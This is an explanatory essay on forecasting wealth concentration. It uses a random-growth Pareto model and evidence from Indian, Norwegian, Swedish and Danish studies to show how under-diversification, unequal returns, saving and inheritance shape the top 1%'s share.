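An investing error that barely moves a share price can still make a large difference to the person who makes it, so such errors matter more for forecasting wealth concentration than for forecasting prices. Alvaredo and colleagues projected that the top 1%'s share of wealth would rise from 33% in 2016 to 39% in 2050, which would require the group's wealth to grow about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. This calculation treats the top 1% as a single pool of money, although its members change. Higher returns, more saving, larger inheritances or luck could each produce a difference that small.

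### Why equal returns aren't enough

In the simplest models of inequality, everyone earns the same return on savings and people differ only in what they earn from work. They save to protect themselves against bad years, so their wealth mostly reflects past earnings. Wealth is much more concentrated than these models predict. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, describe a model by Fabian Kindermann and Dirk Krueger that comes close to the American wealth distribution, but only if the top 0.25% of earners make 400 to 600 times as much as the median earner. In the data, they make at most 34 times as much.

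Unequal returns can create larger wealth gaps than unequal earnings because returns multiply wealth, whereas earnings add to it. Someone who saves an extra $10,000 a year for 30 years has an extra $300,000 before interest, whatever she started with. An extra 5 points of return a year for 30 years would multiply her final wealth by more than four, so the dollar gain is larger for a larger fortune.

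### The random-growth model

Economists often explain the top of the wealth distribution with a random-growth model. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, analyse a general version, and their *Online Appendix to “The Dynamics of Inequality”* applies it to wealth. A simple version needs three numbers:

- ***m*** is the average growth of a fortune relative to the economy. If the return after tax is 6%, the economy grows by 2% and the owner spends 3% of her wealth each year, *m* is 1%.
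- ***s*** is the volatility of personal returns, meaning the ups and downs that one person has and others don't.
- ***d*** is the rate at which fortunes restart at an ordinary size, for example because the owner dies and her heirs divide or lose the money. If *d* is 2%, one fortune in fifty restarts each year.

In the long run, the number of people with wealth above a high level *w* becomes proportional to *w*⁻ᶻ, where *z* is the Pareto exponent. About one in 36 people with more than $10 million also has more than $100 million if *z* is 1.56, compared with about one in 19 if *z* is 1.28.

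To find *z*, suppose that a fortune is multiplied by a random amount *G* over the year. The people above *w* this year are those who were above *w*/*G* last year and didn't restart, so

$$w^{-z} = (1-d) \times \text{average of } \left(\frac{w}{G}\right)^{-z}$$

The *w* cancels, which leaves (1 − *d*) × the average of *G*ᶻ = 1. If log returns follow a bell curve and *d* is small, taking logarithms gives

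$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2z^2 + \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\right)z - d = 0$$

If the whole distribution followed this pattern, the top 1% would own a share of 0.01 to the power (1 − 1/*z*).

| *m* | *s* | *d* | Pareto exponent *z* | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2% | 2.00 | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.56 | 19% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 1.28 | 36% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 2% | 1.13 | 58% |
| 1% | 20% | 3% | 1.50 | 22% |

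In the first row, everyone earns the same return, as they would if they all held the same diversified fund. Fortunes then differ in size only because some are older, and a fortune takes 230 years to reach the top 1%. Raising *s* from 10% to 20% increases the top share from 19% to 36%, although nobody's average return has changed and nobody has any skill. The share rises because some people have many good years, and each gain increases the amount they have invested in the next.

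These shares are approximations, because only the top of a real wealth distribution follows the Pareto pattern. A forecaster can estimate *z* from the top alone, since the top 0.1%'s share divided by the top 1%'s share is 10 to the power (1/*z* − 1). In the United States, the top 0.1% own about 20% of wealth, according to Fagereng and colleagues, and the top 1% own about 40%, according to Equitable Growth's *Wealthier individuals receive higher returns to wealth*. The ratio is 0.5, so *z* is about 1.43. But applying the Pareto formula to the whole distribution with that *z* would give the top 1% only 25% of wealth. The formula is therefore more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers concentration than for predicting its level.

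The forecast is also very sensitive to *m*. With *s* at 18% and *d* at 2%, raising *m* from just 1.00% to 1.17% raises the long-run top share from 33% to 39%. Nobody can predict the average growth of large fortunes that precisely.

### The basic model adjusts too slowly

The shares in the table are long-run values, which could take several generations to appear. Gabaix and colleagues proved that when wealth has no lower limit, the distribution approaches its long-run shape at the rate *d*, so the remaining gap halves every ln 2/*d* years, or 35 years when *d* is 2%. The top of the distribution adjusts more slowly. If we weight people by their wealth, the gap halves every ln 2/(*d* − *m*) years, which is 69 years when *m* is 1%.

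Suppose *s* doubles from 10% to 20% today, and every fortune that restarts does so at the same size. We can then calculate the top 1%'s share without assuming that the whole distribution is Pareto. The share is 20% before the change, about 25% after 30 years, and 39% in the long run. A forecaster who uses the long-run formula to predict the share in 2050 will therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a recent change.

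Gabaix and colleagues tested the model on American incomes, which raise the same mathematical problem. They increased the variance of lasting income changes from 0.01 in 1973 to 0.025, and the model's top incomes rose far more slowly than real ones did. They then considered two ways to speed it up:

- **Some people grow faster than others for a time.** In their example, people in a high-growth group stay there for six years on average. Raising that group's growth rate by 8 percentage points a year reproduced the rapid rise in American top incomes.
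- **Growth depends on size.** If a change in the economy favours people in proportion to how far ahead they already are, concentration can rise immediately.

A forecaster of wealth concentration needs to know whether some investors earn higher returns for years at a time, and whether being rich itself raises a person's returns.

### How an investing error enters

Under-diversification means holding so few assets that one company's performance has a large effect on the owner's wealth. It needn't reduce her average return. Suppose two groups of investors both earn 8% a year on average, but the volatility of returns is 20% in the first group and 40% in the second. Typical growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, so it is about 6% a year for the first group (8% − 2%) and zero for the second (8% − 8%).

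| After 30 years, starting with $1 | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Typical growth a year | 6% | 0% |
| Average wealth | $11 | $11 |
| Median wealth | $6 | $1 |
| Chance of having less than at the start | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the group's wealth owned by its richest 1% | 11% | 45% |

The median investor in the first group ends up six times as rich as the median investor in the second. The second group also becomes much more unequal, because a few lucky investors make up for everyone who falls behind. The last row assumes each person's luck is independent. If the first group all held the same index fund, they would have the same luck and finish with equal wealth, so the difference in inequality between the groups would be even greater.

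### Small and large accounts in India

India is a good place to look for this effect because most of its investors bought individual shares instead of funds. Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish (2018), in *Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?*, took a random sample of 200,000 accounts and followed them from March 2002 to May 2011. They measured inequality as the variance of the logarithm of account size. Logarithms are convenient here because

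$$\ln(\text{size next month}) = \ln(\text{size now}) + \text{log return} + \text{effect of money paid in or taken out}$$

so the change in variance can be split into parts. Returns accounted for 84% of the rise in inequality. Payments in and out contributed another 40%, but their interaction with returns took away 23%, and the opening and closing of accounts took away 1%. Slightly more than half of the contribution from returns came from differences in returns between accounts in the same month, which were almost entirely luck. The rest came from larger accounts' tendency to earn higher log returns.

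| Monthly figures | Smallest tenth of accounts | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks held | 1.6 | 28.9 |
| Volatility | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| Average simple return above the safe rate | 2.99% | 1.70% |
| Average log return above the safe rate | 0.72% | 1.10% |

Small accounts therefore had higher simple returns, by 1.29 points (standard error 0.78), but lower log returns, by 0.38 points (standard error 0.69). Either difference could be due to chance. The difference in volatility is much more certain, at 12.7 points (standard error 0.9).

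Small investors also had good luck as a group, because they favoured small and cheaply valued companies, which did exceptionally well in India during those years. Campbell and colleagues recalculated the results as if such companies had earned only their long-run global average. In the recalculated results, large accounts had log returns 1.6 to 2.2 points a month higher than small ones, with standard errors below 0.5. This is better evidence that under-diversification holds small investors back, as long as global averages are a fair guide to what Indian investors could have expected.

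The 84% is limited as evidence about the richest 1%. It covers only directly owned shares, and a 10% larger account was associated with only about 1.5% more total wealth. The variance of logarithms also treats the gap between $70 and $700 as equal to the gap between $7,000 and $70,000, so it depends heavily on small accounts. Accounts in the top 5% had fairly similar risk and return. Under-diversification in shares therefore helps explain why small investors fall behind large ones, but probably not why the richest pull ahead of the rest of the rich.

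### Lasting differences in Norway

For the very rich, the best evidence comes from Norway and Sweden, where official records cover nearly everything people own. Fagereng and colleagues used tax records for all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. The average return on net worth, weighted by wealth, was 3.8% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points.

People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th. This gap is a poor guide to returns at the top, because many people near the bottom owe more than they own and pay interest on the debt.

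Lasting differences between individuals are more useful for a forecast. After allowing for wealth, the types of asset people held and their exposure to market risk, Fagereng and colleagues found that the standard deviation of individuals' average returns was still about 5 percentage points. If a difference like that lasted for 30 years, someone who earned 5 points more than average every year would end up about 4.5 times as rich as she would have been with average returns. If her return were instead 5 points above or below average at random each year, luck would typically change her final wealth by only about 30%, because good and bad years partly offset each other.

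Luck may account for some of the 5 points. If investors had no lasting differences, but each one's yearly return had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average returns over the study's 11 years would still have a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

Bank deposits help separate differences in returns from rewards for risk, because the state insures them. Fagereng and colleagues still found lasting differences between people in deposit returns, and Equitable Growth reports that people with more education tended to choose banks that paid more. Returns were also correlated between parents and children, though the children of parents with the very highest returns tended to earn returns closer to the average. Risk therefore probably doesn't explain all the differences in returns, although interest on deposits can't account for many large fortunes.

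### Risk-taking by the rich in Sweden

Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, studied the complete balance sheets of Swedish households from 2000 to 2007. Eight years of actual returns contain a lot of luck, so they estimated the return each household could expect from the risks it was taking. Households between the 30th and 90th percentiles of wealth could expect 4.5 to 5 percentage points a year above the safe rate, and the richest 0.01% could expect 8.3 points above it. Bach and colleagues attributed the difference to the market risk that rich households took, and found no sign that these households were better at choosing investments.

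Comparing twins helps separate the effect of being rich from the effect of being a certain kind of investor. Twins tended to have similar expected returns, which suggests that investors differ in lasting ways. But even within pairs, a twin in the richest 0.01% had an expected return about 3.6 percentage points higher than a twin of median wealth, almost the same gap as in the whole population. Wealth itself therefore seems to lead people to take more risk. The comparison isn't perfect, because a twin who likes risk may have become rich as a result.

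The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Fagereng and colleagues used tax valuations of private companies and measured the companies' profits, whereas Bach and colleagues valued private companies by comparing them with companies on the stock market. Bach and colleagues also counted free banking services as part of the return on deposits. Norwegians also had less opportunity to earn rewards for risk, because their direct holdings of listed shares and funds averaged 7.6% of national income, compared with 34.3% in Sweden.

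A forecast of how concentrated wealth becomes depends on why rich people earn higher returns. If they have better information or more skill, they should keep earning more even in bad years for the stock market. If they are only taking more market risk, they will earn less than other people when share prices fall.

Bach and colleagues also tested how far returns explain changes in the top share. They gave each household its actual return and assumed that all households saved the same fraction of their wealth. The top 1%'s share rose by 0.41 percentage points a year in this calculation and by 0.32 in reality. The calculated and actual yearly changes had a correlation of 0.98. This is strong evidence that returns drove concentration in those years, but nobody knew the returns in advance. A forecaster would first have had to predict share prices, house prices and the luck of individual companies.

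### Private businesses

Much of the risk the very richest households face comes from private businesses. In Sweden, the part of the return that wasn't due to the market had a volatility of 27.5% a year for the richest 0.01%, compared with 6% for households between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A rich family's holdings in private companies typically had a volatility of about 40%, and roughly three quarters of the variance was specific to those companies.

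The richest households therefore have the highest average returns, but the typical growth in their wealth is poor. Bach and colleagues estimated growth over 36 years, before tax. The wealth of households between the 80th and 90th percentiles would on average grow 3.7 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate, but that of the richest 0.01% would grow 4.4 points slower. If the richest households were fully diversified, their wealth would grow 2.9 points faster than the safe rate. Many of today's largest fortunes should therefore shrink relative to the rest. The top share could still rise, because a few owners do extremely well and others replace those who fall.

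Keeping most of one's wealth in one company can be rational. A founder may need a large stake to keep control, or to convince outside investors that she will work hard. In the random-growth model, she has the same effect on concentration as a saver who put everything into one stock without thinking about it, because *s* depends on what people hold, not why they hold it. Forecasters who assume that investors are rational can therefore still predict concentrated wealth, as long as they don't also assume that all investors diversify.

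### Patience, saving and inheritance

Patience affects concentration through *m*. Someone who spends 3% of her wealth each year instead of 4% has an *m* one point higher, as if she had earned an extra point of return. Patience also matters in the market-selection models, where a patient investor with mistaken beliefs can outlast a less patient one with correct beliefs.

Thomas Epper and colleagues measured patience among Danish adults by offering them choices between earlier and later payments, then compared the results with official wealth records. More patient people consistently ranked higher in the wealth distribution, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and parents' wealth. This association fits the idea that patient people save more, but doesn't prove it.

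In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026) followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019 to find out why the richest 0.1% had so much more than households in the middle. To measure the importance of saving, they gave the rich households the middle group's saving rate and recalculated their wealth. They did the same for returns, inheritances and labour income, changing one factor after another in every possible order, and averaged the results.

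For households aged 45 to 64, higher saving rates explained 36% of the gap, inheritances 31%, returns 28% and labour income 5%. But the richest households had started out with very different amounts of wealth. Among those aged 50 to 54, a quarter had already been in the top 0.1% of their age group in their mid-twenties ("Old Money"), and another quarter had started with slightly more debt than assets ("New Money").

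| Share of the wealth gap, ages 50–54 | All of the top 0.1% | Old Money | New Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher saving rates | 39% | 31% | 50% |
| Inheritances | 33% | 42% | −1% |
| Higher returns | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Higher labour income | 3% | 1% | 13% |

Private businesses were central to both groups. The richest 0.1% held 85% to 90% of their portfolios in shares and businesses, mainly private ones, while households below the 90th percentile held about 90% of their gross wealth in housing.

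The figure for saving is easy to misread because Hubmer and colleagues count unrealised gains as income. If a founder's company rises in value by $1 million and she spends $100,000, she has saved 90% of that income. She may be no more patient than anyone else, and would have had little to save if the company had failed. Saving and returns are therefore harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Studying people who ended up rich also makes luck look like a reliably high return. However, households that were rich at the start also went on to earn higher returns and save more, so selecting the winners can't explain the whole pattern.

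Hubmer and colleagues also tested five existing models of wealth inequality. Four of them matched the concentration of wealth, but none matched how people became rich. In most of the five, inheritances explained more than half of the wealth gap between the top and the middle. In a model that relied on rare, extremely high salaries, labour income explained 57% of it. A model can therefore reproduce the share of wealth the richest hold today and still be wrong about the effects of a change in inheritance tax or business profits.

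### Which errors change the forecast

Investors' mistakes can cancel out in market prices and still make wealth more unequal. Suppose 10,000 households each put $10,000 into one of 100 equally good companies, chosen at random. About 100 households choose each company, give or take ten, so demand for each company's shares is close to what it would be if every household split its money equally among all 100. Prices are therefore about right, but each household earns the return on only one company. If half the companies double in value and the other half lose half their value, about half the households finish with $20,000 and the rest with $5,000, whereas each would have had $12,500 if it had split its money equally.

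The price depends on the sum of investors' errors, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The spread of wealth depends on the squares of those errors, which can't cancel because they are never negative. Arbitrage doesn't stop the errors from widening this spread, because informed traders correct prices without correcting other investors' portfolios.

How much an error changes the concentration of wealth depends on how much of a person's wealth it affects, how long it lasts and whether rich and poor people make it equally.

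| Error | Effect on the top 1%'s share |
|---|---|
| Holding very few assets | Large if they make up most of a person's wealth |
| High fees or excessive trading, year after year | Raises it if poorer investors lose more, lowers it if richer ones do |
| Staying out of shares | Raises it when shares do well, because the rich hold more of them |
| A mistake that helps one year and hurts the next | Small, because much of it averages out |
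| Choosing badly in a small share account | Almost none |

If someone with a $200,000 home and $2,000 in shares sees her shares lose half their value, she loses about 0.5% of what she owns. Loss aversion or probability weighting may explain her choice of shares very well, but neither will much affect a forecast of wealth concentration. But if a founder has 90% of her wealth in one company and that investment loses half its value, she loses 45% of what she owns.

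An error that costs everyone the same percentage of their wealth doesn't change anyone's share of the total at first. If it persists, it can reduce concentration, because fortunes grow more slowly relative to wages and *m* falls. A forecaster who knows only that investors make costly mistakes therefore can't tell whether the top share will rise or fall.

The forecast for wealth concentration also depends on the forecast for the stock market, because some households own no shares. If shares return 7% a year and bonds 4%, a household that keeps its savings in bonds for 30 years will have about 43% as much as one that holds shares and earns the full 7%. With Vanguard's much smaller margin, the household would lose little by not owning shares. A forecaster who expects shares to do much better than bonds should therefore also expect wealth to become more concentrated, unless poorer households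 start to buy shares.
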